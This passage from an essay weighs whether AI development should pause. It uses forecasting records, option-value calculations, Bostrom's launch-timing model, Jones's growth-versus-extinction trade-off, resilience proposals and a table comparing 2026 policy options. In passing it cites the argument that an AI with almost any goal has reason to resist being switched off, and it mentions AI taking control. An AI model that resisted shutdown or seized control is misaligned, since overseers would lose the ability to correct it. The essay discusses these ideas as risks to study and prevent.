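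Past forecasts show only partly how far ahead people can predict. Forecasts of AI ability contained large errors even over two or three years, and there is almost no evidence about how accurate forecasts are over longer periods. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the people who did best on short-run questions did not share a particular view about the risks by 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy is of little help in deciding whose long-run view to trust.

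In mathematics this year, new ideas clearly sped up innovation more than bottlenecks slowed it. But mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to accelerate, because mathematicians need no laboratories, patients or suppliers. Nobody has yet shown that AI has reversed the long decline in research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues found across the American economy.

Fisher and Severini also claim that the two camps disagree about philosophy more than about facts. An experiment by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, supports this claim. Specialists and superforecasters discussed long-run dangers for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's mind. The events of autumn 2026 did change minds, which suggests that surprising results persuade people better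 than arguments. But those who moved furthest, such as Lifland and his colleagues, already expected AI to transform the world and changed only when they expected it to happen. Fisher and Severini's thesis therefore describes disagreements about the long-run future of society well, but is less accurate for disagreements about what AI will be able to do next year.

### Beyond superintelligence

Vinge thought that prediction would become much harder once superintelligence existed. Foreseeing exactly what a greater mind would do requires being as intelligent as that mind. As a young writer, Vinge proposed a story about a man with superhuman intelligence, and the editor John W. Campbell turned it down, saying nobody could write it. Later writers compare the arrival of superintelligence to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which no information returns.

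One reply is that people can often predict a result without predicting the details. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives the example of a chess beginner who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict that the grandmaster will win. A wider gap in ability makes the result easier to predict, even though the moves become harder to foresee. A superintelligent system would still need energy and could not send signals faster than light. Russell makes a prediction of this kind when he argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off.

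The beginner's prediction works because grandmasters want to win. If the grandmaster had agreed to lose, the same skill would make a loss almost certain. So the reply supports only the conditional prediction that a superintelligent system with a certain goal will probably succeed if nobody of similar ability opposes it. Nobody can predict much about the outcome without knowing which goals developers will give such systems and how many rival systems there will be. Vinge's barrier would limit prediction least in the world that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, where one institution has fixed its values for millions of years, because that world's future would be easier to predict in outline than our own.

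### Predictions that change the outcome

Predictions about AGI, unlike predictions of eclipses, can affect the outcome, because they influence the people who decide whether to build it. Suppose it would cost a company an extra $100 billion to rush its research, and that a decisive lead over its rivals would be worth $1 trillion. The expected gain exceeds the cost only if rushing has more than a 10% chance of giving the company that lead, so it should wait if it thinks the chance is 5% and rush if it thinks the chance is 20%. If it rushes, its rivals have a reason to rush too, even if its estimate was wrong.

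Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Refugee physicists urged the United States to begin work because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. The German army had given up hope of a wartime bomb by 1942, but the American project continued and succeeded. Fisher and Severini think that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They hope that more doubt would give governments room to act. However, believing in AGI can only make it arrive sooner if it is possible to build.

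A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little failed on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great. A warning about AI that prevented a disaster could also look like a false alarm.

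In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reactions. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast frightens people into reducing the risk by half a point. A forecast of 30% would reduce the risk to 15% and turn out too high. A forecast of 20% would reduce it to 20% and be right. But this works only if people react gradually. If a government ignored forecasts below 25% and cut the risk to 5% in response to forecasts of 25% or higher, no published forecast would be correct.

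Forecasters of AI usually deal with this by stating what they assume about the response. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume there will be no deliberate slowdown. Others estimate the response separately. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing would delay AI at the level of top experts by a year or more. He calculates that adding the panel's estimates to Lifland's forecast makes the median date seven to nine months later.

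Forecasters can also have something to gain. In "The Politics of Superintelligence", a 2025 essay for Noema, James O'Sullivan of University College Cork argues that talk of superintelligence serves the companies trying to build it, because it makes their plans look like humanity's fate and distracts from the harm AI already does. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some executives of warning of danger because they want regulations that would keep out new competitors. If self-interest can explain both promises and warnings, it is little help in judging whether a particular forecast is true.

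If company leaders had exaggerated to attract money, their forecasts should have been much worse than those of people with nothing to sell. But over the 18 months that Todd examined, the leaders were slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters were too pessimistic by a wider margin. The leaders' interests are still a good reason to check their predictions, especially about jobs, where their record is worse.

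O'Sullivan's political point holds despite this reply, because a forecast can be accurate without the outcome being inevitable. A property developer who announces a tower and then builds it has predicted correctly, even though the council could have refused permission.

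## What depends on the prediction

Governments and AI companies can make the mistake of preparing for a turning point that never comes, or of failing to prepare for one that does. Similarly, a council deciding whether to approve a tower can refuse a harmless building or approve one that people regret for a century.

If governments prepare for an irreversible change that doesn't happen, AI companies and their investors lose profits, taxpayers pay for unnecessary inspections, and customers wait longer for useful products. A richer society could make up most of these losses later. But nothing could compensate a patient who died waiting for a treatment that AI would have found, and a government that had learned to monitor every large computer might keep doing so after the fear had passed.

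Failing to predict a real turning point would also harm people who had no say, including those in countries that build no AI and those not yet born. Tax-funded payments could replace lost wages, but nobody could reverse extinction, and people might never be able to remove a ruler with an army of loyal machines.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She also thinks a society that stopped developing AI would almost certainly start again, since people would not forget something so useful. The pseudonymous wolajacy replies in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment, which would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. There is some evidence for both views, since funding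 for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered each time, but only after years.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. If people wait, they can still build on the land later, but if they build and regret it, they cannot get the wilderness back. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call option value, for anyone who expects to learn more. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion that year.

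The result holds even for someone who does not fear risk and cares only about the average outcome. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn something before taking that step.

Suppose that building a powerful AI now has a 92% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and an 8% chance of bringing a permanent loss of 1,000. The expected value is

0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 12

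Suppose waiting makes both the gain and the loss a tenth smaller. If people learn nothing while they wait and then build anyway, the expected value is 0.92 × 90 − 0.08 × 900, or 10.8, which is less than if they had built at once. If they are certain to discover any danger, they will build only when it is safe, and the expected value of waiting is 0.92 × 90, or 82.8.

Between these extremes, let d be the chance that people detect the danger if there is one. Waiting is then worth

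10.8 + 72d

This equals 12 when d is about 2%. If delay halved the gain and the loss, the formula would be 6 + 40d, and people would need a 15% chance of detecting the danger. In both formulas, waiting is worse than building now if people have no chance of detecting the danger.

The 2% figure makes waiting look like an easy choice only because building now is barely worthwhile when the chance of disaster is 8%. The table shows the results for lower chances.

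| Chance of disaster | Build now | Wait and learn nothing | Wait and learn everything | Detection needed if delay costs a tenth | Detection needed if delay costs half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 80.1 | 89.1 | 99% | Waiting never pays |
| 2% | 78 | 70.2 | 88.2 | 43% | Waiting never pays |
| 5% | 45 | 40.5 | 85.5 | 10% | 90% |
| 8% | 12 | 10.8 | 82.8 | 2% | 15% |

False alarms also reduce the value of waiting, because they lead people to give up a safe AI. If the chance of disaster is 8%, delay reduces the AI's value by a tenth, and people detect half of all dangerous systems, waiting is better than building now as long as fewer than 42% of safe systems cause false alarms.

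With perfect detection, the option value in the original example is 72, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. For someone who would otherwise build now, the information is worth only 70.8, because waiting also loses some value. The paper adds that some of these results change when the choice is not all or nothing, as with AI, which developers can build and release in stages.

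### Irving's case for a pause

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, now has the same role at Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disputes about AI, which he expects to remain open until it is too late to change course. He concludes that people must act without the answers, and calls for a pause in AI development now.

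This seems to conflict with the theory of option value, in which waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something. There is no conflict if the disputes are just slow to settle, because a pause would give people more time to settle them before the point of no return, but the conflict remains if the only way to settle them is to build the dangerous system. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer to this bleaker view. It compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff in fog, and argues that people will never be certain where the edge is.

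If the chance of disaster is 50%, as Irving estimates, and the gain and loss are the same as before, building now has an expected value of −450, so it is not worthwhile even without counting option value. It would become worthwhile only if people could detect more than 90% of dangers, or make AI safe enough to bring the chance of disaster below about 9%. These thresholds depend on the invented gain and loss, but they show that someone who accepts Irving's estimate should require a pause to achieve much more than someone who starts from 8% would.

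### What a pause would have to achieve

Besides delaying AI, a pause could allow progress in making it safe and in evaluating how dangerous it is, two kinds of progress that Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The worked example includes only evaluation, but a small improvement in safety would also justify waiting. If people learned nothing about whether their own system was dangerous, but a tenth's delay lowered the chance of disaster from 8% to 7.8%, waiting would be worth 12.8. Irving's plan for a company that pauses by itself includes moving staff to safety research for this reason.

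Evaluation may be harder to improve. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that an AI capable of great harm is safe. If so, d could be low however long the pause lasted, unless researchers found better methods.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models imperfect tests, in which a system with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. If the risk stays the same between tests, this system has a 33% chance of passing five in a row. A system with a 10% risk has a 59% chance, and one with an 80% risk has about a 3 in 10,000 chance. Such tests would expose a very dangerous system but could not reliably distinguish a moderate risk from a small one. They would also be useless if a company released the system regardless of the results.

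People who want a pause disagree about when it should happen. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing briefly before wide deployment, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues against waiting that long, because companies and governments would by then have more money and power at stake, making it harder to stop.

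### The permanent cost of delay

Arrow and Fisher's wilderness would still be there after a delay, but many patients would die waiting for cures that AI could have provided. Amodei (2026) argues for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, although he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

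About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and not to Russian roulette. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that building superintelligence kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

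(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This comparison assumes a choice between building now and never building. Bostrom also works out the best time to launch if safety research lowers the risk by the same percentage every year. The best delay is

(1/k) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁))

where p₀ is the risk today and k measures how fast it falls. The yearly death rates are m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ with it, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, he recommends launching at once.

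| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delays are longest when research moves at a moderate pace, because very slow research achieves too little to be worth waiting for and very fast research is soon finished. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the model is when the chance that everyone will die is still about 19%.

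These delays are probably too short even on Bostrom's own terms. A death rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The rate for people alive today will rise as they age, but it will stay well below 2.5% for many years. If the death rate m₀ is 1%, the best delay for a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year is more than eight years instead of eight months.

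Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count too, reducing the risk of extinction could justify even a very long delay. In his note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and admits that the paper leaves out other important factors.

People alive today would not all choose the same launch date for superintelligence. A healthy 20-year-old could wait 15 years for a safer system, but most 85-year-olds would not live that long, and Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the old, sick and poor would favour an earlier launch. His argument is a serious objection to assuming that delay does no harm, but its conclusion depends on superintelligence extending life enormously and on whose interests are counted.

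### Rivals who keep building

Waiting also achieves less if a rival builds the same system first. Suppose the rival's success would be worth only 50 to the waiting country, while a disaster would still mean a loss of 1,000. If the rival built first, the waiting country's expected value would be 0.92 × 50 − 0.08 × 1,000, or −34. If the country could detect every danger and the delay reduced its expected value by a tenth, waiting would be better than building first unless the rival had more than a 61% chance of building the system during the delay. If the country could detect only a fifth of dangers, this limit would fall to 22%.

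*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and voluntary steps to slow AI progress, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants American companies to pause as soon as possible, to show that they are serious, while their government tries to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

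Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests something similar for a single company, which would stop training more capable models and resume if its competitors did not follow. This limits what the company could lose. Irving also disputes the writer Scott Alexander's claim that getting companies to promise a pause under certain conditions is simply easier than getting them to pause. He argues that such a promise commits them to acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to do.

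A pause would also fail if a rival could steal the work. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal them during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

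### Growth and the risk of extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them. In his main example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Because the percentage gain in income is ten times the risk of extinction, using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person spends in a year.

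Jones starts from American estimates that a year of life is worth about six times yearly spending. This multiple rises as people get richer, because another holiday matters less to them and being alive to enjoy their holidays matters more. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the multiple reaches ten after 40 years, when incomes are about 55 times higher and society has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction.

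Society should stop much sooner if extra income loses its value faster. Another common assumption is that each doubling of income adds only half as much well-being as the last. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when incomes have risen by 57% and the total risk has reached about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, even the bolder society should never start, because the limit on the value of life is then five times yearly spending, and life is already worth six times yearly spending.

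Two people could therefore agree on every prediction about AI and still want opposite policies if they disagree about how much another doubling of income is worth. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also saves lives, since they would then be risking death for a longer life as well as more money. This brings his result closer to Bostrom's.

The basic model has no option value, because society knows the risk from the start and learns nothing more. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* so that a pause can make AI safer. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

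### Tiny chances of enormous losses

In the summer of 2026, just after winning a Fields Medal, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. One argument for such work, given by Gowers (2026) in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, is that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives on average if they could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%.

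Critics object that this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed man asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man is telling the truth at one in a quadrillion, so the man promises him more than a quadrillion times what is in the wallet. If Pascal decides only by the average outcome, he has to hand over the wallet.

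Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. Suppose an institute has a 0.1% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.09% chance of causing it, because its discoveries might help companies build more powerful AI. The expected benefit is then a tenth of what it would be without that risk, and a slightly different guess would make it negative. Nobody can measure such chances accurately enough to know which is larger.

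These objections have little force against a risk of 8% or 50%. They matter more to someone who accepts the 0.38% median estimate that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Homeowners insure against less likely fires, but if extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 and delay loses a tenth of the gains, this risk is too small to make waiting worthwhile, even if people were certain to detect the danger. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the loss were above about 2,600. At low probabilities, the decision depends on how bad extinction is compared with ordinary gains, which no forecast can settle.

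### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they do not want governments to base policy on such estimates. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend preparing society to withstand and recover from whatever harm occurs, an approach they call resilience. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents, and help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software before attackers do.

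They contrast this with keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, that policy would reduce competition and concentrate power for no good reason. One leak or theft could also undo it.

Investing in resilience reduces the need to wait because it reduces the loss from a disaster. In the worked example, if society could recover well enough to cut that loss from 1,000 to 200, building now would be worth 76, and a delay of a tenth would be worthwhile only if people could detect more than half of all dangers.

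Resilience is a good policy for cyberattacks, accidents and many kinds of misuse, but it is a poor substitute for prevention where people would get only one chance. Nobody can recover from extinction, and a permanently disempowered population may have no way to use its backup systems.

### Policies under both forecasts

Governments can act before the dispute about timing is settled. In November 2026, the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both agreed that society needs a serious plan in either case, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty.

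One way to choose a policy without probabilities is to compare the most each could lose relative to the best choice in hindsight. In the worked example, building now loses 1,000 if AI is dangerous, and never building loses 100 in missed benefits if it is safe. Waiting with perfect detection loses at most 10, so it is the best choice by this measure. But when detection is impossible, the best choice by this measure is never to build, even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion. The method helps find policies that do tolerably well under both forecasts, but people still need a rough idea of the odds.

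The proposals and decisions of 2026 differed widely in this respect. In August, 1,376 people working on advanced AI signed an open letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time", according to Deseret News (2026). In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) called for a ban and argued against waiting for another warning.

| Policy | Example from 2026 | If a turning point comes | If none comes | Can people undo it? |
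|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare to slow down | The August open letter | Governments can act sooner | They have spent some money on preparations | Yes |
| Withdraw a model | The US order against Anthropic in June | It stops one company for a while | Users lose a useful tool | Yes, and this one lasted less than three weeks |
| Pause on conditions | The November plan by Irving | It buys time if rivals follow | The company loses part of its lead | Yes, by resuming training |
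| Ban superintelligence | The September proposal by Miotti | It prevents disaster if every country obeys | People pay for enforcement and may lose some useful research | In law, but perhaps not in practice |
| Build as fast as possible | The November essay by wolajacy | Success brings huge benefits, and failure may be permanent | Ordinary benefits arrive sooner | Not if AI takes control |

The June order was easy to reverse but achieved little, because rival models that stayed online could find the same flaws. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, concludes from this that governments should focus on controlling the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop the technology.

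A ban could achieve more but would be harder to undo, because governments would need a way to enforce it. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The amount of surveillance would depend on what the ban covered. Inspectors could watch a few dozen huge data centres without watching citizens, but they might need much wider powers if improved algorithms let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

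Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. It could push research into secret military projects, or last so long that hardware improved and AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. An expiry date would help prevent this, because the ban would end unless lawmakers voted to renew it.

Preparing to slow down is the cheapest policy in the table, but it works only if people begin early. Before governments could pause AI development together, they would need to know where the largest data centres were, agree on what counted as a dangerous training run, and train inspectors whom both the United States and China would admit. If they waited for clear evidence of danger before starting, they might be unable to pause when they wanted to.
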